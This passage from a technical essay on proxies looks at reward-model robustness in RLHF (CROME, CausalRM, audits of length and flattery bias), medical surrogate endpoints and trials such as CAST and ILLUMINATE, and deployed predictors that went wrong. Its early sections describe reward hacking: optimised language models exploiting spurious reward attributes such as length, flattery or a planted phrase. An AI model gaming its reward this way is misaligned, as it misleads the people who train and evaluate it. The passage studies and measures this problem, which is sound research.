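This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

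RewardBench is a benchmark of answer pairs in which the better answer is known. Across six combinations of base model and training format, CROME's average accuracy on it was 1.1 to 5.5 percentage points higher than that of RRM, an earlier method based on extra training pairs. In the best-scoring combination, an ordinary reward model got 81.2%, RRM 82.5% and CROME 87.8%. Most of the gain came from safety and reasoning questions. CROME did worse than RRM on ordinary chat in five of the six combinations, and on the hardest chat questions in three.

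Srivastava and colleagues also ran best-of-n selection on 2,985 prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. Among the comparisons that had a winner, CROME's share of wins over RRM barely changed, from 66% at n = 4 to 67% at n = 32. CROME's wins rose from 28% to 45% of all comparisons, but RRM's also rose, from 14% to 22%, because there were fewer ties. The optimisation pressure was mild compared with that in Gao and colleagues' experiments, which went up to n = 60,000. The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.5 at n = 32 and about 10 at n = 60,000.

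In ablations, which left out or replaced parts of the method, every version with ties did better than one with causal edits alone. The unrelated-question ties worked best on RewardBench. On reWordBench, which rewords inputs without changing their meaning, the best ties were those in which the language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one.

The size of the gain also depends on which language model writes the attributes and edits. With Gemma-3-27B, a smaller open model, the gain over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining gain as a sign that the method's strength comes from its causal design and not only from the language model's knowledge. The result is some evidence for that view, but the gain halved while the design stayed the same.

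Their theoretical result also covers fewer cases than the method. It shows that ideal edits let a regression recover the true causal attributes even among a great many spurious ones, but it assumes that no causal attribute affects a spurious one. The example from Gao and colleagues breaks this assumption because informativeness causes length. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere that causal attributes can change spurious ones, and they designed the unrelated-question ties partly for this case.

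### Splitting the representation

In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate causal from spurious attributes without any edits. Their method, CausalRM, divides the language model's internal representation of a prompt and answer into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and computes the score from the causal part alone. An adversarial network is trained to predict people's preferences from the non-causal part, while the representation is trained to make that prediction fail. Other loss terms limit how much information each part carries and require the two parts together to reconstruct the original representation.

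The only outside information in this procedure is the preference labels, which don't identify which attributes are causal. The objective favours putting whatever predicts preferences into the causal part, whether it is a real cause or a spurious attribute, so calling this part causal is an interpretation.

Yang and colleagues tested CausalRM on an attribute they knew was spurious because they had added it themselves. In the training data, they put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. As a result, exactly one answer had the phrase in 68% of the training pairs, and in 94% of those pairs it was the preferred answer. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected answers. Training on the altered data instead of clean data lowered the ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 points and CausalRM's by only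 1.7. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* ran a similar test with the phrase "Yes, you are right."

That 2025 paper found that the ordinary reward model was generally the least accurate on natural examples, especially when many training answers contained the phrase.

The ablations suggest that much of CausalRM's resistance comes from limiting information. Accuracy on the altered test data was 70.6% for the full method, 67.3% without the adversary and 66.8% with a single undivided representation. Without either limit on information, it was 46.0%, worse than guessing. A tight limit may favour attributes that are useful across many examples over a phrase that helps in only some of them, but those attributes may not be causal.

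### Accuracy before and after optimisation

Yang and colleagues also used their reward models to train a language model on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. These problems have correct answers, so the researchers could measure the target directly. They compared CausalRM with three other models: an ordinary reward model; GoalRM, which learns representations by contrasting good and bad answers; and InfoRM, which uses a single representation that holds limited information.

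| Reward model | Accuracy on answer pairs, familiar tests | Correct final answers after training, familiar tests | Accuracy on answer pairs, new tests | Correct final answers after training, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 67.8% | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 85.6% | 89.6% |

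Before this training, the language model gave correct final answers 66.9% of the time on the familiar tests and 80.0% on the new ones. CausalRM did best throughout, but among the other reward models, accuracy on answer pairs poorly predicted how well the trained language model would perform. On the new tests, the ordinary model, GoalRM and InfoRM were within 0.8 points of one another in accuracy on answer pairs, but the language models trained with them differed by up to 39 points.

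A more accurate reward model can give worse results in training. On MATH, one of the familiar tests, the ordinary reward model was more accurate than CausalRM (60.2% against 58.4%), but training with it lowered the share of correct final answers from 53.3% to 50.1%. Training with CausalRM raised the share to 56.1%.

InfoRM collapsed because the language model trained with it often produced incomplete solutions without the required box around the final answer, so the grading program had no answer to mark. The failure appeared only once training had produced these solutions. If nearly all the solutions in the test pairs were complete, accuracy on those pairs couldn't have revealed that InfoRM would reward incomplete ones.

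Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation. Their reward models differed in size and amount of data but had the same design, whereas Yang and colleagues compared different designs. The two findings are compatible if accuracy on held-out comparisons predicts robustness reasonably well within one design but poorly between designs. A developer choosing between methods would then have to run the optimisation to find out which is more robust.

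### Rewriting as an audit

Yang and colleagues also checked for length bias by grouping correct solutions by length and comparing the average scores. CausalRM's scores varied least between groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.12 for two methods that were told to ignore length. The baseline reward models penalised long solutions, the opposite of the usual bias. But long solutions may come from harder problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

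*RATE* (2024) uses a language model to rewrite an answer with one attribute changed, such as its length, and measures how the reward model's score changes. The rewriting usually alters other things as well, such as grammar or tone. To detect this, *RATE* rewrites the answer a second time to undo the change. If the rewrites affected only the chosen attribute, the score would return to its original value.

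Suppose a long answer scores 2.0, a shortened version scores 1.0, and a version lengthened again scores 1.6. Comparing the first two gives an estimated length effect of 1.0. But the two rewrites together lowered the long answer's score by 0.4, even though they restored its original length. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives 0.6, which is a better estimate if the incidental changes from rewriting lower the score by about the same amount in both directions.

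Automated edits can also change more than intended. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) examined a reward model for code by planting errors in correct programs. The software that produced the faulty versions also standardised their layout, while the correct programs at first kept their original layout, so the faulty programs could be identified by layout alone. The audit also found that correcting the scores for length was not enough, because the reward model responded differently to a comment and a docstring (a built-in description of a function) of the same size.

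Audits also suggest that the direction of a bias depends on the reward model. *reward-lens* (2026) compared two public models on pairs of answers that differed in one attribute. Skywork penalised confident wording and heavy formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded both. With only two pairs per attribute, this is very weak evidence, but it is a reason to audit the model in use instead of assuming that it rewards long, confident answers.

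### Who decides which attributes are causal

CROME says that it needs no list of spurious attributes, but it does need a list of causal ones, and its ties treat anything the language model leaves off that list as spurious. RRM instead assumes that features of an answer are spurious if they don't depend on the prompt. An audit by rewriting can't check either assumption, because it measures how an attribute affects the score, and a developer still has to know whether the attribute also affects quality.

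Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that the best length for an answer depends on the task. If the ideal is 100 words for a summary and 800 for a story, then going from 200 words to 400 makes the summary worse and the story better. A reward model that ignored length would be wrong about both. *BiasReducer* (2026) has a language model flag length only when an answer is much longer than the request warrants. This definition is more sensible, but it relies on another model's output to settle the causal question.

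As with contribution scores, the effect also depends on how the length changes. Repeating a paragraph, adding a worked example and adding caveats can each lengthen an answer from 200 words to 400, but they may affect its quality differently.

Treating length as always spurious can make a reward model less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues of two common corrections for length. Both reduced the correlation between length and score, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failures on prompts where people preferred the longer answer. *Reward Bias Substitution* also argues that correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards other attributes that correlate with it. When length is corrected, it considers flattery and expressed confidence the most likely substitutes. A correction can therefore pass a test for the bias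 it targets and still leave the reward model unsafe to optimise.

Sometimes the labels themselves are the problem. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of a language model that judged answers by a written set of principles. The principles discourage flattery, but the fitted model gave it a positive weight. If the judge does favour flattering answers, flattery is a cause of the label, and randomised editing won't remove the effect. The effect is spurious only relative to the target the principles describe. Penalising flattery directly reduced the effect, and the paper also suggests fixing the sign of such weights in advance. Doing so uses knowledge about the target that the preference data don't contain.

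## Randomised trials in which a proxy was pushed

Medicine has the longest record of pushing a proxy and then measuring the target. Drug trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a quickly measured outcome such as blood pressure or tumour size, in place of deaths or heart attacks. In several cases, researchers later counted deaths or heart attacks in a further trial and found that a treatment that had improved the surrogate harmed patients.

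### The surrogate paradox

Let T be the treatment (1 for patients who receive it, 0 for the others), S the surrogate and Y the outcome, with higher values better for both. Suppose that

S := T + noise, and Y := 0.5S − 0.8T + noise

The treatment raises the surrogate by 1, and this raises the outcome by 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The treatment also lowers the outcome by 0.8 through a direct path, such as a side effect. The total effect is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the treatment does harm even though it raises the surrogate and the surrogate raises the outcome.

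The correlation between surrogate and outcome does not reveal this. Within each arm of a trial, one more unit of S goes with 0.5 more of Y. If the arms are equally large and S has a variance of 1 in each, the pooled slope is still positive, at 0.34. Treated patients with a high surrogate do better than treated patients with a low one, but all treated patients do worse than they would have done untreated.

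### Three routes to the paradox

VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, studied when a treatment's effect on a surrogate has the same sign as its effect on the outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists the three questions he proposed for judging the risk that the signs differ, and each question corresponds to a causal graph.

- Might the treatment harm the outcome without going through the surrogate? The graph is T → S → Y with an added arrow T → Y, as in the example above.
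- Might a common cause explain why surrogate and outcome go together? The graph is T → S → Y with S ← U → Y.
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? The graph is T → S → Y, with a patient's type V affecting both S and Y and changing the strength of the two original arrows.

For the second route, let U have variance 0.5 and let

S := T + U + noise (variance 0.5), and Y := −0.3S + 1.6U + noise

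Here the surrogate S is itself harmful, since raising it by 1 lowers the outcome by 0.3. But within an arm, patients with one more unit of S have on average 0.5 more of U, which adds 0.8 to the outcome, so the observed slope is −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5.

With normal noise of the right size, this structure produces the same data on T, S and Y as the first one. A randomised trial that recorded all three would therefore show that the treatment does harm, but not whether the harm comes from a side effect or from the surrogate. If the next drug raised S by 1 and did nothing else, it would raise the outcome by 0.5 in the first structure but lower it by 0.3 in the second.

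*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces an example by Chen and colleagues that shows the third route. The example uses invented numbers, and its surrogate is whether a patient's irregular heartbeats are under control.

| Patients | Heartbeat under control, without and with the drug | Gain in survival from control | Effect of the drug on survival |
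|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of patients | 98% and 79% | 98 points | −18.6 points |
| 70% of patients | 2% and 99% | 1 point | +1.0 point |
| Everyone | 31% and 93% | 30.1 points | −4.9 points |

In this example, the drug has no side effects. It controls the heartbeat in many more people, but most of them gain almost nothing from having it controlled. In the minority whose lives depend on control, the drug works less well than no drug.

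### Conditions that exclude it

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, taken from a 2024 paper by Parast and colleagues, that together exclude the paradox. The last column applies them to the first example.

| Condition | Data needed to test it | Does it hold in the example? |
|---|---|---|
| In each arm, patients with a higher surrogate tend to have better outcomes | Surrogate and outcome in both arms | Yes |
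| The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upwards | Surrogate in both arms | Yes |
| At every value of the surrogate, treated patients do at least as well as untreated ones | Surrogate and outcome in both arms | No, they do 0.8 worse |

The first two conditions imply that moving untreated patients to the higher surrogate values of the treated arm would improve their average outcome. The third implies that replacing them with treated patients who have those same values would not worsen it.

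A randomised trial can record the quantities in all three conditions. But a trial with enough data to test the third has already measured the treatment's effect on the outcome, so researchers do not need a surrogate. If a trial records only the surrogate, researchers can test only the second condition and have to judge the third from what they know about the drug.

Yin and colleagues give a criterion that needs no outcomes from patients on the new treatment. It applies when the surrogate and outcome are each either good (1) or bad (0), and it assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogate. It also requires a value of γ, the average effect of the surrogate on the outcome, from an outside source. Among untreated patients, let p be the share whose surrogate and outcome are both good, and q the share for whom both are bad. Let r be the share of treated patients with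 a bad surrogate. The paradox is impossible if γ is larger than at least one of 2p + q and p + r.

In the heartbeat example, γ is 0.30, which is less than the smaller of the two, p + r = 0.30 + 0.07 = 0.37, so the criterion correctly does not rule out the paradox. Yin and colleagues also prove that when γ is too small to meet the criterion, some structure with the paradox fits the same data, so no other criterion could rule it out from those data.

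They call the criterion testable, but only the comparison can be tested, not the assumption that the treatment affects the outcome by no other path. The criterion is also very hard to satisfy. For a trial that assigned 4,733 people with type 2 diabetes to intensive or standard control of blood pressure, they took normal blood pressure to raise ten-year survival by 1.35 percentage points, whereas the criterion required more than 68.8 points, or 92.7 if the treatment could also act by another path. They concluded that trials of blood pressure drugs should record deaths as well as blood pressure.

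A correct average can also hide harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (Ma, Yin and colleagues, 2017) constructs a case in which the treatment never worsens anyone's surrogate, a better surrogate never worsens anyone's outcome, and the treatment raises the average outcome by 3 percentage points. The treatment still harms 23.5% of patients. The paper's practical example is warfarin, which prevents strokes but can cause fatal bleeding.

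### Suppressing irregular heartbeats

Frequent premature heartbeats after a heart attack are associated with a higher risk of death, and several drugs suppress them. Regulators approved one such drug on this basis, according to *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes CAST, the trial that tested whether suppressing these heartbeats improves survival.

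According to Veeva's trial record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, twenty-seven centres began enrolling patients in June 1987. The investigators first gave the drugs openly, and only patients who responded to them entered the randomised, double-blind stage. In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many people taking them had died. NEJM Clinician gives the total deaths after an average of ten months, and the trial's final analysis breaks them down by cause.

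| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Yin and colleagues repeat an estimate that flecainide killed over 50,000 people. The trial can't confirm this figure, because it also depends on how many people outside the trial took the drug and how ill they were.

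The result shows that suppressing premature beats with these two drugs raised mortality in this kind of patient, but it shows less about the causal graph. Damage to the heart could cause both the premature beats and the deaths, which would make the beats a sibling of the target. A common cause alone would not explain the extra deaths, though. They require a harmful path from the drugs to death, which could run through the suppression of the beats or bypass it.

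Chen and colleagues' explanation is less likely here, because the open stage should have screened out patients whose heartbeat got worse on the drug. The investigators then compared a third drug, moricizine, with placebo, and stopped that comparison in August 1991, again because of excess deaths. Since all three drugs were harmful, the harm is less likely to come from a peculiarity of one of them, but they could still share a side effect. The final analysis of encainide and flecainide described the mechanism as unknown.

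### Raising HDL cholesterol

HDL is the "good" cholesterol, and people with more of it tend to have less heart disease. The drug torcetrapib raises HDL by blocking CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. The ILLUMINATE trial randomised 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease to atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, either with torcetrapib or alone.

After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL had risen by 72% and their LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, had fallen by 25%, both in the intended direction. But NEJM Clinician reports that the trial, planned to follow patients for an average of 4.5 years, ended after a median of 550 days of follow-up because of higher mortality. A Pfizer spokesman quoted in KevinMD's *RIP Torcetrapib* (2006) said that when the trial stopped in December 2006, 82 patients had died on torcetrapib and 51 on atorvastatin alone, out of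 about 7,500 in each arm. In the published analysis, the death rate was 58% higher on torcetrapib (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%), and the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher.

Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) gives two possible explanations for the harm seen with torcetrapib. The drug may have had a side effect unrelated to CETP, which would be a direct path from the drug to the outcome. Or blocking CETP may itself do harm, perhaps because the resulting HDL doesn't work normally. In that case, the trial raised the amount of HDL, but protection depends on how HDL functions.

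Blood pressure was the obvious candidate for a side effect, since it rose by 5.4 mm Hg on torcetrapib. However, the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises had lower mortality than those with smaller ones. This is only weak evidence against blood pressure, because nobody randomised patients to large or small rises, and the healthier patients may have been the ones whose blood pressure responded most. The same caution applies to the finding that deaths were more common among patients with large changes in potassium or bicarbonate. That finding would fit a side effect through aldosterone, a salt-regulating hormone that rose on torcetrapib.

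*Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib* (Barter, Rye and colleagues, 2012) reports the harm only in patients taking 10 mg of atorvastatin. Comparing torcetrapib with control within that group is close to a small randomised trial. But doctors set the atorvastatin dose to reach a cholesterol target, so the difference in harm between dose groups could be due to the dose or to something else about the patients who needed only 10 mg.

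The trial therefore shows that torcetrapib is not a safe way to raise HDL, but it does not settle whether HDL protects anyone. Concluding from the trial that HDL is merely a marker would be the same kind of leap as concluding from the correlation that HDL is a cause.

### Hormone therapy and the perfect correlate

Hormone therapy after the menopause lowers cholesterol, and people with low cholesterol have less heart disease. Partly for this reason, doctors long assumed that the therapy would protect the heart. The Women's Health Initiative compared oestrogen plus progestin with placebo in a randomised trial, and the hormones increased the number of cardiac events.

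*A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (Baker and Kramer, 2003) compares this result with that of statins, which lower both cholesterol and deaths from heart disease. The two results fit a graph in which cholesterol is a cause of heart disease and the hormones also do harm by another path. Baker and Kramer presume that this path involves blood clotting, but the trial's result doesn't identify it. In that graph, cholesterol is a parent proxy that is safe to push with a statin but unsafe to push with these hormones.

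In their main argument, Baker and Kramer show that a surrogate can fail even if it correlates perfectly with the outcome among the patients in each arm. Many researchers had believed that surrogates fail because this correlation is imperfect.

Suppose S is a marker of disease and Y is the eventual damage, so lower values are now better. For every patient, Y = 2S in the control arm and Y = 3S in the treated arm, so the correlation between S and Y is exactly 1 in both arms. If the treatment lowers the average marker from 10 to 8, average damage rises from 20 to 24. In the earlier example, the lines for the two arms had the same slope but different heights, whereas here the slopes differ.

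A treatment could change the slope by removing the harmless part of what the marker counts. Aspirin reduces adenomas, growths in the bowel from which most colorectal cancers are thought to develop. If some adenomas are dangerous and most are harmless, a drug could reduce the total while raising the share that are dangerous. Baker and Kramer point to a similar result in a trial of finasteride. Fewer men on the drug developed prostate cancer, but a larger fraction of the men on the drug had high-grade tumours, the kind most likely to kill.

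The surrogate would lead to the right conclusion if the lines for the two arms coincided. This is the Prentice criterion, which requires that treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value have the same distribution of outcomes. The surrogate would also work if researchers could predict both lines accurately from earlier studies, which Baker and Kramer think is rarely possible. Even coinciding lines don't rule out side effects that appear after the trial has ended.

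### Validation across many trials

Correlation among patients was the wrong thing to check, because the decision concerns the effect of a treatment. An alternative is to treat each past trial as one data point. For trial i, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, aᵢ, and its effect on the target, bᵢ, and then fit

bᵢ = α + βaᵢ + error

If the points lie close to the line, the effect on the surrogate predicts the effect on the target. Suppose past trials give α = 0 and β = 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the errors. If we ignore uncertainty in the fitted line, a new treatment that raises the surrogate by 1 should raise the target by 0.5, give or take 0.2. To keep the chance of harm below 2.5%, the treatment must raise the surrogate by at least 0.39, since 0.5 × 0.39 is about 1.96 × 0.1. *Surrogacy marker paradox measures in meta-analytic settings* proposes measures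 of the probability that the two effects have opposite signs and of the surrogate benefit needed to make harm unlikely.

The method forecasts from past treatments, so the new treatment has to resemble them. If none of the past treatments shared the side effect of the treatment in the first example, the method would predict an effect of 0.5 for that treatment, but the real effect would be −0.3, eight standard deviations lower.

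A perfect fit doesn't remove this problem. Suppose that all the past trials tested the harmful drug from the first example at different doses. A dose that raises the surrogate by a lowers the target by 0.3a, so every point lies on the line b = −0.3a. The line predicts the effect of the next dose of that drug very well, and *Surrogacy marker paradox measures* observes that a paradox that always occurs is harmless to anyone who knows about it. But for a new drug without the side effect, the line predicts a harm of 0.3 per unit of surrogate, when the true effect is a benefit of 0.5. The slope describes the old drug's whole effect on the target per unit of surrogate, and only part of that effect passes through the surrogate.

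*Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* says that a surrogate should ideally lie on the causal path from treatment to outcome. It distinguishes cases where all, some or none of the effect passes through the surrogate. There is good reason to expect the relationship to carry over to a new kind of drug only when all of the effect does, and even then the patients must be similar. Baker and Kramer therefore warn against using a surrogate validated in one class of drugs to assess another. They add that there are seldom enough trials for the method, and that its predictions can be very imprecise because results vary so much between trials.

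### Short-term metrics in online experiments

Technology companies can run many more trials than medical researchers. A streaming service that wants subscribers to stay for a year may have two weeks to judge a new home page. It can apply the same regression used for drugs to its past randomised tests, looking for a short-term metric where the tests' effects on the metric predicted their effects on retention. It can then use that metric to judge new designs.

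With many tests of small changes, however, sampling error can create a proxy out of nothing. Suppose that clicks and retention correlate at 0.6 among users, but that changes which raise clicks are no more likely than others to raise retention. In some tests, chance puts keener users in the treatment group, which raises both estimated effects. If the true effects have variance 1 and the sampling errors have variance 4, the estimated effects correlate across tests at

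0.6 × 4 / (1 + 4) = 0.48

An analyst would probably conclude that clicks are a moderately good proxy for retention, although increasing clicks has no effect on retention on average. Each test was properly randomised, but the mistake comes from estimating the effects on clicks and retention from the same users.

One remedy is to split the users of each test at random and estimate the effect on clicks from one half and the effect on retention from the other. The errors are then independent, so the false correlation disappears on average. However, the estimates are noisier, so a real relationship will also look weaker.

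Even a well-chosen metric can become unsafe once it is the goal. Past tests cover only the changes designers tried before they were rewarded for clicks. That reward gives them a reason to try misleading headlines, which are a new kind of treatment, just as a new class of drug is. The company would have to run some tests for the full year to find out whether the old relationship still holds.

### Paying people to change what a classifier scores

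Borrowers try to change a proxy because someone is scoring it, which patients don't usually do with a surrogate. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans by phone and set the amount with models that take phone-use data as input. For *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight built an app that imitated such a lender and paid people according to what it predicted about them. An earlier version, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), reports that the field experiment had 1,557 participants.

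Participants answered a survey in Nairobi and installed the app. According to the AEA RCT Registry entry, the researchers assigned them a treatment each week and the app invited them to opt in to a "challenge". Some challenges paid for a single behaviour, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts. These showed that outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, texts were easier to change than calls, and the average length of calls was easier to change than its variability.

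Other challenges paid people according to the app's prediction. One offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed from a person's phone use that they had a high income. The researchers compared two rules for making the guess. The standard rule, LASSO, is a regression that drops weak predictors and is fitted on the assumption that behaviour will not change. For the other, which they call strategy-robust, they used the results of the first challenges to predict how people would respond.

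In their model, a person whose natural behaviour is x, facing a rule that pays β per unit of it, changes it to

x + β/c

where c measures how costly the behaviour is for that person to change. If β = 2 and c = 4 for everybody, each person adds 0.5 units and each score rises by 1. The designer can subtract 1 from all the scores and lose nothing. But if c = 2 for half the people and the rest can't change the behaviour at all, the scores of the first half rise by 2 and those of the second half stay put. Two people with the same income then get different scores, and no constant can correct for it. The experiment did find large differences between people, and those who described themselves as tech-savvy found it easier to change their behaviour.

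The strategy-robust rule chooses its weights to minimise the error after people have responded to the rule. It was more accurate on average than the standard rule once people had money at stake. Revealing the details of the rule to participants reduced the performance of the standard rule by 23% and that of the strategy-robust rule by 9.3%, with standard errors of 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points.

This is a randomised test of gaming, and it supports the "read only" verdict for proxies that people can change without changing the target. It was not designed to detect improvement. Making more calls for a week is unlikely to raise anyone's income, and the 2020 version sets aside behaviours that cause the target. A real lender can't set them aside so easily. That version also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for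 saving in digital accounts. Savings may help a borrower repay, so saving to get a larger loan could raise the target too. To find out, a lender would have to randomise the incentive to save and record who repays.

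## Predictors in use: what case reports show

A lender could run a trial that randomises an incentive to save, but many organisations put predictors into use without a trial. Outsiders learn about those predictors largely from case reports. This section describes three such reports and a hypothetical medical example of harm that routine monitoring would miss.

### A health score trained on cost

US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing and appointments. Many choose the patients with a commercial score that predicts what each person's care will cost. The target is need, and the graph is

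need → cost ← access to care ← race

In the causal graph, cost is affected by both need and access, where "access" covers everything that decides whether a person who needs care gets it. The developers ignored the arrow from access to cost when they chose cost as the label (the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict).

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

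The score looked fair as a forecast of cost. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of cost makes Black patients look healthier than they are. Leaving race out of the model's inputs, as the developers did, doesn't prevent this.

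Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in their label. The table describes the patients whom each model placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
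| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The model's inputs already included diagnosis codes, so the manufacturer could probably have found the gap before selling the score, but it could not have observed how doctors would respond to the score until they used it. Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients they enrolled were Black. At each score level, picking patients at random would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. The doctors therefore corrected very little of the gap.

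The new label is a better measure of need, but it doesn't show who benefits from the programme. Health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding those who benefit most is a causal problem. They didn't test whether enrolling different patients would make anyone healthier.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the next case the label was right. A project in the mid-1990s predicted which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. The graph has two routes from asthma to death:

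asthma → death (raises the risk)

asthma → intensive care → death (lowers the risk)

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project in which one method learned a rule that asthma lowers pneumonia patients' risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and this worked so well that these patients died less often than the others.

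Suppose, for illustration, that 25% of asthmatic patients would die if treated at home and 6% die in intensive care, compared with 11% of patients overall. If every asthmatic patient in the records received intensive care, a model fitted to those records correctly predicts a 6% risk of death for asthmatic patients. If a hospital treats this as low risk and sends them home, it removes the arrow from asthma to intensive care in the causal graph, and their risk rises to 25%.

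So the missing route was through treatment. Comparing intensive care admissions for patients with and without asthma would have revealed it. But the same records would provide little evidence about how asthmatic patients fare at home, because so few had gone home.

The researchers noticed this rule before it could harm any patients. On one dataset, neural networks had predicted deaths much better than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk than a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.) The project still rejected the networks because, although the researchers could have repaired the asthma problem, they couldn't read the networks to look for others like it. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, but they could fix it by changing the weight on asthma.

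They were right to worry about other patterns. Caruana and colleagues later fitted a more readable model to data from 14,199 of the project's patients. The model also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, and they suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that the old neural network had probably learned the chest pain pattern, but nobody knew at the time because the rule-based method had not produced a rule for it.

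How to repair the model depends on which paths in the causal graph explain the low death rate among people with asthma. In a talk, Caruana (2017) mentioned that they also tend to seek care sooner. If early treatment explains part of the low death rate, that part might persist when hospitals send them home, but none of it would if intensive care explains it all. Caruana and colleagues suggest making the weight on asthma positive or setting it to zero, but the death records don't determine which is right.

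### A harmful forecast that still validates

The pneumonia researchers found their problem before using the networks. Once a hospital acts on a forecast, its monitoring may make a harmful policy look successful. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen, using theory, simulations and a hypothetical cancer centre.

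The centre has given radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, it decides to treat only those with good predicted survival, and it predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Deployment adds a route to the graph:

tumour growth → survival

tumour growth → predicted survival → radiotherapy → survival

The strength of the last arrow depends on how fast the tumour grows. Radiotherapy helps patients with fast-growing tumours and does nothing for the others, so the new policy withdraws it from the patients who benefit.

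Suppose the centre has 100 patients of each kind. With radiotherapy, 60 of those with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. The model predicts 60% and 40%, which is exactly right. Without radiotherapy, only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours survive. When a model divides patients into just two groups, van Amsterdam and colleagues show that

AUC = ½ (sensitivity + specificity)

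Sensitivity here is the share of survivors with the better forecast, and specificity is the share of non-survivors with the worse one.

| | Before the new policy | After the new policy |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/80 = 0.75 |
| Specificity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 80/120 = 0.67 |
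| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people die and the AUC rises, because the patients who lose their treatment already had the worse forecast. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that when a centre that used to treat everyone restricts treatment to the patients with the better forecast, this AUC never falls, provided the treatment harms neither group.

Conversely, a model's AUC can fall because acting on its predictions helps patients. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and doctors give the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. This prevents 20 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.60. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC would withdraw a policy that prevents heart attacks.

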